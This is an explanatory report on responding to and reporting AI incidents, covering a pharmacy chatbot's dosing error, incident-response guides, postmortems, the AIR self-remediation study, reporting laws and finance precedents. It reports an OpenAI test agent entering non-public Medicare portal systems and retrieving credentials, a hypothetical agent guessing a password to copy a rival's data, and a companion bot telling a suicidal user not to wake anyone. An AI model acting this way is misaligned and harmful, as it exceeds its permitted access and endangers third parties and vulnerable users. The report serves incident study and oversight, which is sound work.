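The prompt edit is an obvious possible cause, but the log shows that the web team also replaced a leaflet on Monday. The old leaflet had one page for each strength of syrup, and the new one puts both strengths in a single table. The provider might have changed something too. The model's name in the log is the same as last week's, but the settings around it could still have changed.

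The engineer can separate these causes by replaying saved conversations. He takes the exact text the model received, up to the customer's last message before the dose, and has the model reply again. He then repeats this with only one part changed, such as the prompt. If the conversation used a tool, he supplies the saved result instead of running the tool again, because stock levels and prices may have changed since.

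One replay per version is useless when the fault is intermittent. Suppose he runs both prompts equally often and finds two bad replies, both with the new one. If the prompts were equally faulty, each bad reply would be as likely to come from one as from the other, so both would come from the new prompt one time in four. For *k* bad replies, the chance is

(1/2)ᵏ

With five bad replies, it falls to about 3%. The engineer therefore needs enough replays to collect several failures, not just one.

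He also has to replay the new version rather than rely on the failures that customers saw. A conversation noticed because it went wrong may have gone wrong by chance, so a fresh run will often look better even if nothing has changed. If he reran the father's question once with the old prompt and got a correct answer, he might credit the old prompt for a lucky result.

For a fair comparison, he uses all 20 syrup conversations in which the customer hadn't mentioned the strength, including the 15 that had gone well. He replays each one 20 times with each combination of prompt and leaflet, which makes 400 replies per combination. A program flags each reply that gives a dose without asking about the strength, and a pharmacist reads the flagged replies and a sample of the others.

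| | Old leaflets | New leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0 bad replies in 400 | 3 in 400 |
| New prompt | 8 in 400 | 96 in 400 |

By 1 p.m. the cause is fairly clear. The two changes together produced 96 bad replies, compared with roughly 11 expected if they had acted separately. The single table made it easy to mix up the strengths, and the new line discouraged the question that would have prevented the mistake. The old prompt with the old leaflets produced no bad replies on today's model, so an unannounced change by the provider can't explain the fault by itself.

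The 400 replies in each cell are less informative than replies from 400 separate conversations would be, because replays of the same conversation tend to fail in the same way. The 96 failures came from 14 of the 20 conversations, so the fault is widespread. If they had all come from five conversations, the result might have reflected something odd about those five.

### Repair and closure

Restoring the old prompt would be quick, but it still gave three bad replies in 400 with the new leaflet. That error rate might be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but not for questions about medicine. Restoring the old leaflets too would remove the known fault, so the engineer restores both on Wednesday afternoon. Dose answers stay disabled because the model could still confuse two strengths for some other reason.

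Another line in the prompt telling the assistant to ask about the strength would be hard to verify, because the team would need about 3,000 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Marlow chooses a fix that depends less on the model. When a customer asks about a medicine with two strengths, the software shows a picture of each bottle, and the customer taps one. The software then displays a dose from a table of about 150 entries, which a pharmacist can read in full. The model still has to identify which messages are about a dose, so the engineer replays the 28 syrup conversations with the new software and adds vaguely worded ones, such as "how much for a toddler?"

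Nelson and colleagues suggest setting a time limit for any workaround, such as a few hours or two weeks. The manager sets a two-week limit on the switch-off, so that someone has to review it even if everyone is busy. The repaired feature passes its tests on Friday and returns for a tenth of customers on Monday, and a pharmacist reads every dose reply for a week.

She closes the incident only after the team has contacted the known customers, checked the other medicines, added the father's question to the evaluation suite and agreed who will make the remaining changes. Marlow never finds the two anonymous customers, so it records how it tried to find them. Virginia ODGA's schedule allows four hours for assessment and containment, five business days for the investigation, ten for corrections and 20 for the final review. Marlow meets all of these limits, but four hours would have been far too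 long to contain this fault. Marlow contained it within 22 minutes of the father's call.

### Do the official guides cover bad advice?

Most guidance on incident response comes from cybersecurity, where incidents usually involve an attacker. The father's case doesn't, so Marlow's staff could easily open the wrong guide.

| Guide | Harmful advice without an attack | Most useful part for Marlow |
|---|---|---|
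| NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Not covered | Ranking incidents, checking their extent, conditions for recovery |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Covered in name, with little practical detail | Log fields, roles, exercises |
| OWASP | Partly covered | Examples that include bad advice |
| Virginia ODGA | Covered | Timed steps that a small team can follow |

Nelson and colleagues limit their guide to adverse cybersecurity events. They define an incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break a law, a security policy or a rule on acceptable use. The syrup answer exposed no data and involved no intruder, so it could count only if it broke a law or one of those policies. The guide's general steps still work, but an organisation that copied the definition into its plan might reject the father's report.

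The Coalition for Secure AI counts unsafe output and bias as incidents. But its triage starts by confirming that a security incident has occurred and classifying it by type of attack. Its six sample playbooks, step-by-step plans for particular incidents, all deal with attacks such as poisoned training data and stolen credentials. A deployer would have to write its own playbook for cases where the assistant gives bad advice.

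*GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, is written for security incident responders. But its opening examples include Air Canada's misleading chatbot as well as several security exploits, and one section covers how to tell AI incidents from cyber incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, published a definition of an AI incident in 2024, so the guide's claim in July 2025 that no authoritative governmental body had defined one was too strong. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes the passage containing that claim in a 2026 presentation.

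Virginia's template is the best starting point for Marlow. It explicitly covers AI systems that give inaccurate results affecting citizens, and it is short enough to read during an emergency. Marlow would need to add the Coalition for Secure AI's log fields and a rule of its own for warning customers. It would also have to work out for itself how to diagnose incidents, since Natanzi and Tang list incident response for adaptive language-model systems among the problems that research has not yet specified well.

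### Postmortems without blame

The next week, the manager holds a meeting to write the postmortem. Software companies borrowed the word from medicine for reviews of outages, long before they used language models. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made an influential case for "blameless" postmortems, arguing that engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that explain a failure. Google's engineers described a similar practice in a 2016 book on running large services.

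A blameless postmortem at Marlow covers what the prompt's owner could see when he approved the new line. One that blamed him might conclude that he was careless, but that wouldn't explain why a sensible person approved it. The new prompt passed the evaluation suite because all the dose questions named the strength. The approval form showed him the new line but not the new leaflet, and the web team didn't know that the assistant used its leaflets.

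| Finding | Change | Person responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test question left out the strength | Add 30 vague dose questions | Chief pharmacist | 1 week |
| Leaflets could change without a test | Run the suite after every leaflet change | Engineer | 2 weeks |
| The approver couldn't see other recent changes | List them on the approval form | Prompt's owner | 2 weeks |
| Two customers were unreachable | Offer a phone number field before any dose answer | Operations manager | 1 month |

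The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of resolution and giving every action an owner and a deadline. Nelson and colleagues think lessons often shouldn't wait for recovery to finish. Marlow, for example, could have told its web team on Wednesday afternoon to stop replacing leaflets, since another change that week might have caused a second incident.

As critics point out, a blameless review can hide who was responsible. Suppose a director demanded shorter answers and refused to pay for a pharmacist's review. If the postmortem mentions only "pressure to shorten replies", it leaves out the director's decision, and he may make the same one again. The company needs facts such as "The commercial director declined a clinical review on 2 March". The postmortem should therefore record decisions and the roles of the people who made them, including senior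 people, without being used to punish anyone.

The rule also doesn't cover an employee who knowingly gets around the approval system, as xAI says somebody did with Grok in May 2025, because that is different from approving a bad line in good faith. Nelson and colleagues recommend telling human resources when an insider has acted maliciously, and Marlow can do that in a separate process so that the postmortem stays useful. A blameless review protects staff from being made scapegoats, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes the father and shouldn't shield the company from a claim.

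Blaming one person can hide responsibility just as well. xAI's co-founder blamed Grok's February instruction on one employee and announced no new control.

### What organisations say in public

Other deployers can learn from a company's internal postmortem only if they can read it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied how often that happens by analysing 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mostly news articles, from the AI Incident Database. In 2023, the database's editors began to mark reports that contained an official response from the developer or deployer.

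Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports the editors had marked, covering 48 incidents, and found that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded how victims, parents or politicians had reacted. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, pointed to the outside company that had supplied the articles. The developer of a hospital program that predicts sepsis said its customers could adjust the model.

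Only five reports were official statements that a company volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64, but the 97% figure fits 163.) The five statements covered Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a security robot that ran into a toddler, and Google's inaccurate images of historical people. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned.

That judgement is too harsh in Google's case. Richards and colleagues discuss a short statement on X, but Google also published a longer post in which Prabhakar Raghavan gave two technical causes for the images. The example shows the method's main weakness. The database holds what volunteers find and submit, almost entirely in English, so a missing response may only mean that nobody submitted it. The study also uses data from March 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed postmortems.

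Having an obvious company to hold responsible did not make a response more likely, though comparisons between groups suffer from the same bias as the totals. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those marked as having a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses, because the public and lawmakers reacted when there was no company to answer for them. Richards and colleagues found no responses at all for one typical kind of incident, in which a business or individual had deployed a big technology company's language model. Harbour Line and Marlow would belong to this group.

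Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that organisations get better responses than individuals. Microsoft answered Tay's offensive posts with a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it launched a formal investigation within a month. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a company could plausibly try harder for a business partner than for a stranger. Marlow can guard against this by sending the father its findings without waiting for him to ask.

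### Rehearsals and staffing for a small deployer

Marlow has one engineer and no security team. It still needs someone to lead the response, someone to investigate and someone to contact customers. In a very small company, the leader can also contact customers, but whoever is reading logs should do nothing else.

Each job needs a deputy. If each of three people is reachable in 80% of emergencies, independently of the others, all three are reachable in only 51%. With one equally reachable deputy for each, all three jobs are covered in 88%. Deputies can come from outside the company. Nelson and colleagues describe incident handlers who are on staff, on contract, or available from a supplier or partner when needed. Marlow could pay the firm that built its assistant to answer the phone outside office hours, if the contract states what the firm may switch off.

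Reducing the hours that need cover may be cheaper. If no pharmacist is on call between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., the assistant can stop answering dose questions during those hours and give the number of a public health line. Some parents will miss the service, but if the assistant kept answering, a wrong answer at midnight would go uncorrected until morning.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends technical drills and quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. Four one-hour exercises with six people take 24 working hours a year, which even Marlow can manage. The manager could read out the father's complaint and then add complications, such as an engineer on holiday or a reporter on the phone. Staff should carry out at least two steps for real, by switching off dose answers at a quiet hour and finding a particular conversation from the day before. Through discussion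 alone, they wouldn't discover that the switch no longer works or that only a former employee has the password to the logs.

Marlow should time both steps and repeat the exercise after it changes supplier. It can also vary the scenario, because a team that has practised only for leaked data will look for a leak even when the problem is something else. One exercise might begin with a complaint that turns out to be false, so that staff get used to stopping a service before they are certain something is wrong.

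### Can software handle part of the response?

Some assistants, called agents, use tools as well as answer questions. They can delete a file or send a payment in seconds, before any manager sees a complaint. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that lets such an agent respond to some incidents by itself.

A person first writes a rule with three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harmful result in plain English, and a remedy that lists what to do about it. In one example, the trigger is the action "pour", the check is whether liquid has landed on an electrical appliance, and the remedy is to turn the appliance off and clean up the spill. After each use of the tool, the agent examines its surroundings and decides whether the harmful result has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a second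 rule that blocks similar future plans before the agent acts on them.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5, and gave them tasks designed to cause harm. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had dealt with it. The totals below add up the results for each category of risk.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Extra time on safe tasks |
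|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that it could reverse | Not reported |
| Household tasks | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 44% |
| Using a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 40% |

The written remedies made a clear difference. When the researchers removed them and let the agent work out its own response, its success rate fell from 92% to 81% on household tasks and from 98% to 77% in the browser. (These rates differ slightly from the table's, and the browser figure counts only the incidents that the agent detected.)

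The results are impressive for known risks, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the rules after reading descriptions of the risks in the test, whereas Marlow did not know that a syrup would cause trouble. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to 85% for code and 89% for the browser. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal objects. Others included impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file.

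Of the 567 code incidents, 445 were in categories that the researchers treated as irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. A fast response can't undo those, so the agent still needs limits on what it may do.

The system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but with a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The browser agent also failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks, so it may never have reached the steps that could have set off an alarm.

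The blocking rules also seemed to work. When the agent repeated the same 100 household tasks, incidents fell from 67 in the first round to five in the second and two in the third. This shows that the agent can avoid repeating an incident, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can avoid new ones.

Marlow couldn't have used this system against the syrup answer, because it checks what happens after a tool runs, and the assistant only wrote a sentence. If the assistant could also reserve medicines, a rule might cancel an order for the wrong strength. The automatic blocking rules would need more care, since each one changes the assistant's behaviour without anybody's approval. Blocking an order is usually safer than completing it, so Marlow could let a new rule take effect at once and have a pharmacist decide the next morning whether to keep it.

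## Who must be told about an incident, and how soon?

Marlow Pharmacy warned the parents it could reach, but it probably did not have to report the incident to any AI regulator. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York mostly require reports from the companies that develop models, and only about deaths, serious injuries and other grave events.

### The reporting duties

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
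|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
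| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both EU articles concern a "serious incident", which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

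A system is high-risk if it works in a listed area, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. A ferry company's customer assistant does neither. Deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. The EU presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so Article 55 applies only to the largest developers. The EU's code of practice gives developers who sign it fixed deadlines for a first report in place of "undue delay", including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

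SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model's files and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

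Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 depends on those rules to define which systems are high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect until they apply.

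### Three incidents under these laws

In the first invented incident, Harbour Line's assistant promises a passenger a refund that she cannot have, and she loses her fare.

In the second case, a user of Lantern, a companion app that runs on a large provider's model, writes at night that he wants to die. Lantern replies with sympathy and advises him not to wake anyone. He then attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries.

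In the third, a freight broker's agent, also running on a leading commercial model, is asked to compare prices. It guesses a password, enters a rival company's server and copies a price list.

| Law | Refund promise | Advice in a crisis | Agent in a rival's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | No, unless the app counts as high-risk | No, unless the agent counts as high-risk |
| Article 55 | No | Yes, if the model's provider learns that its model contributed | Perhaps, if the breach is serious |
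| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No, as only one person was hurt | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a dangerous way |

Nobody has to report the refund promise, or most other everyday failures of assistants. Harbour Line may still owe the passenger her money, as Air Canada did in Moffatt's case.

In the other two incidents, Lantern holds the conversation and the broker holds the agent's logs, but these laws don't require either company to report. Article 55 does require their provider to report, but the provider may never hear about the incidents. Any report would also go to an authority, not to the rival whose server the agent entered. If the price list contains personal data, EU data protection law gives the rival 72 hours to notify its regulator, but that period starts only when the rival discovers the intrusion. Harbour Line can't rely on these laws for warnings about its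 own model either, so it needs a contract that requires its provider to pass them on.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

Lantern also has to comply with SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't apply to Harbour Line's bot. It might cover a health charity's support chatbot if the bot remembers users and keeps them company.

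An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, without information that identifies users.

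The yearly number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Lantern's worst conversation wouldn't be counted, because Lantern made no referral, while a chatbot that shows the crisis message to users who don't need it would report a high total. A rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms. The law would be more useful if it also required a count of conversations in which a reviewer found that a referral should have appeared but didn't. But users harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and this gives operators a stronger reason to make the protocol work than the yearly count does.

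### The Medicare portal

The best-known case of late notice, from 2026, involved an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing. The model was meant only for internal use and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. One of its tasks was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent had trouble finding the figure and got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that Services Australia runs for the national health insurance system. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read anyone's medical records.

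The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from emails and messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in chronological order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
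| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff read the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in American time. By Australian dates, OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. It apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but didn't tell the agency.

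ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave much the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also said the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

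The extra weeks didn't make the notice accurate. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. But in its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), relayed by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia would have been better off with a rough warning in August and a correction later. OpenAI apologised in the same statement for the breach and for its handling of the response.

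Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called the use of a public mailbox "unacceptable". His criticism was fair, but the government was slow too. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the report waits a day and a half in an inbox. The government needs to publish a contact that is staffed at night, and companies need to use it.

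A 15-day legal deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. But SB 53 probably didn't apply, because nobody was hurt and nothing in the public account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California. Article 55 is aimed at models on the European market, and this one was unreleased.

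A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make anyone look for incidents sooner. OpenAI found the breach only because it began reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that the company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, so nobody could test the claim.

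On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. It puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication is sensible while a security hole in a website is still open, because attackers could learn about it from the announcement, but that doesn't justify delaying a private call to the website's owner.

### What Australia has decided so far

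On 10 November Albanese announced that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* goes further than the published text, reporting that Australia will oblige AI companies to report immediately when a model goes rogue. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so at the start of December a company in OpenAI's position still had no new duty to report.

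### How much belongs in a first report?

A company that follows Kwon's lesson needs to know what a partial report should look like. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing frameworks differ on how much detail about the cause to include at first. The European Commission's template starts with simple questions, such as what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The frameworks from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, call for detailed categories of cause at the outset.

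Sidhu and colleagues favour stages. The company would label each report as initial, follow-up or final, an identification number would link them, and every answer would carry a mark for known, estimated or unknown. Under that scheme, OpenAI could have sent something like this in mid-August:

> One of our agents entered your Medicare statistics portal on 19 June without permission. We know it ran commands on the server. We estimate that it read no patient records. We don't know whether it read passwords or keys. Please secure the public reporting page now and call this number at any hour. We will send an update within two days.

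Forms also need clearer questions. The Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it. Harbour Line might correct its false refund answer in an afternoon, while the passenger waits three months for her money. The company could enter either date, so a regulator couldn't meaningfully compare how long incidents lasted at different companies.

### Should small failures and near misses count?

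Some researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues want mandatory reports of every incident, however minor, and of near misses, because failures that look trivial one at a time can add up to serious harm. The difficulty is the number of reports. If 1% of Harbour Line's 1,000 daily conversations went wrong, the company would file 3,650 reports a year. A thousand companies like it would file 3.65 million, and a regulator spending ten minutes on each would need more than 350 full-time readers.

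Quarterly totals by type of error, with individual reports only for severe cases, would show most of the same patterns for far less work. But even totals require a rule for whether a recurring failure, such as a wrong deadline given to 450 passengers, counts as one incident or many. No such rule exists yet, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as an open problem.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a structured argument, before releasing a frontier model, that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument would be an incident, whether or not it caused harm, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't break into protected servers,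 it would have to report even a single break-in.

This definition is attractive because it covers near misses without covering every wrong refund. But a developer that makes vague claims would have less to report, so someone outside the company would have to check the argument first. As written, Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would have missed the Medicare agent, although he notes that it could in principle extend to internal systems.

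### Do mandatory reports discourage candour?

A company that expects punishment may hold back details, as an engineer might. It may also investigate less or decide that an event falls just below the reporting threshold. The temptation is greatest when outsiders are unlikely to find out. Suppose a company would lose 10 units in fines and bad publicity by reporting a breach, and an unreported breach has a 5% chance of coming to light. A purely selfish company would report only if the penalty for concealment exceeded 10/0.05, or 200 units. Legislators can raise the penalty for hiding a breach or reduce what a company loses by reporting one.

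California has made it cheaper by exempting incident reports from its public records law. In Australia, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI models. Unless the law limits how prosecutors may use a report, a prompt and detailed one could become the main evidence against the company that wrote it. (Aviation deals with this partly through confidential reporting.)

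The laws are too new to show whether they make companies less frank. The Medicare case offers some evidence for each side. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Australia, and it volunteered a breach that might have stayed hidden, but it took at least 29 days to do so. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. That was easy to say in front of angry politicians, but they may well mean it, because a rule for everyone keeps an honest company from being the only one with a breach in the news.

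The inquiry's early advice to the government was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert would have less to lose from a report than the company does, but could have reported the Medicare breach in June only if somebody had been checking the training runs.

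## What can finance, medicine and aviation teach?

Stockbrokers, drug researchers and airlines had procedures for approving texts, stopping dangerous activity and learning from accidents long before anyone deployed a language model. Organisations that run assistants could copy these procedures, but each depends on conditions that may be missing for an assistant, such as a text that stays the same or an investigator with legal powers.

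### A supervisor's signature before publication

American brokerage firms can't publish most of their advertising until a qualified supervisor has approved it. The requirement comes from *2210. Communications with the Public*, a rule of FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers under the oversight of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule sorts written messages by audience size. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a "registered principal", a supervisor licensed for the role, must approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which a firm can supervise more flexibly. The firm keeps a copy of each approved text, along with the approver's name and the dates of approval, first use and last use.

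Some retail communications also go to FINRA's reviewers, usually within ten business days of first use. In their first year, new firms must file theirs ten business days before use. Since a principal must approve a text before the firm files it, the reviewers' results show how many problems the principals missed. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives the figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Filings | Number | Broke the rules |
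|---|---|---|
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Before first use, all firms | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |

New firms account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 failures among texts filed before use. Excluding those firms, the failure rate drops from 24% to about 6%. Established firms may have better approvers, or they may have learned from earlier review letters what FINRA objects to. Either way, a signature from someone with the right licence is a weak safeguard in a firm that has never had outside criticism. The figures exclude bad drafts that principals stopped before they reached FINRA, so we can't tell from them whether approval is worth the effort.

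Harbour Line could easily copy the named approver and the dated record. It would be harder to get the same assurance from approval, because an approved prompt only influences what the model writes, whereas an approved advertisement reaches every reader in the approved words. A broker's prompt might include "Never promise a return", and the assistant might still tell a customer that a fund "should do nicely". FINRA doesn't require a firm to refile a text based on a template it has already filed if the firm changes little more than the statistics. That exemption is safe because the template fixes all the other words, which a prompt doesn't do.

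FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or a program wrote them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, one investor's exchange with a chatbot would probably count as correspondence, while a standard answer sent to more than 25 investors a month would probably count as a retail communication. A similar division makes sense for other assistants. A reviewer would approve each script word by word, approve the prompt together with its test results, and then read a sample of the replies.

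Supervisors need to review more than a token sample. If a broker's assistant sends 10,000 replies a day and each takes a minute to read, reading them all would take 167 hours, or 28 supervisors working six hours each. A supervisor who reads 300 random replies and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% break the rules, but 1% would still be 100 replies a day. FINRA's *Communications with the Public*, a chapter of its guidance on common failings, criticises firms for choosing inadequate samples and for not reviewing messages in other languages they did business in. A firm whose assistant answers in Polish therefore needs a reviewer who reads Polish.

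Approval can also depend on who receives a text. On 15 October 2026 the SEC approved a change that lets brokers show projected returns in more cases, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. The projections should go only to investors with the resources and expertise to understand their limits. A firm can restrict a brochure through its mailing list, but for a chatbot it would also have to approve the software that identifies the user.

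In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement that firms approve every retail communication in advance, partly because AI can produce so much text so quickly. Each firm would decide in writing which communications need approval before use, considering such things as the complexity of the product, the author's qualifications and any history of problems. A firm that didn't review everything in advance would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence that it had done so.

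FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, but its own figures give some reason to doubt that. It also wants to let firms publish certain comparisons of investment funds before its staff review them, because only 13% of these broke the rules, against 24% of all texts filed before use. But new firms inflate the 24%, and 13% is still higher than the 10% for texts filed after use. Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reports that a coalition of state regulators has urged FINRA to monitor AI communications more closely. So brokerage is a poor precedent for relying on prompt approval alone, because its regulator already doubts that advance approval can keep up with AI and would rely more on monitoring.

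### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Supervising a system by sampling its actions is too slow if the system can do serious damage in minutes. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, learned this on 1 August 2012. The facts come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

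Knight's order-routing program, SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old feature of the program, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending orders once the exchanges had filled the customer's order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter to another part of the program and doesn't retest Power Peg |
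| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on the router's servers but misses one of the eight |
| 1 August, 8.01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 1 August, 9.30 a.m. | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending orders without limit |

The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. Knight switched it on by reusing a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so never stopped sending orders.

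In the 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails that could have warned staff of the problem, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display account limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

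Engineers then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag started Power Peg there too. Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC listed several controls that could have prevented or limited the loss. A second technician could have checked the installation. Software could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a limit on the firm's total exposure could have automatically blocked further orders. Knight also needed clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, because its engineers tried to repair the router instead of disconnecting it.

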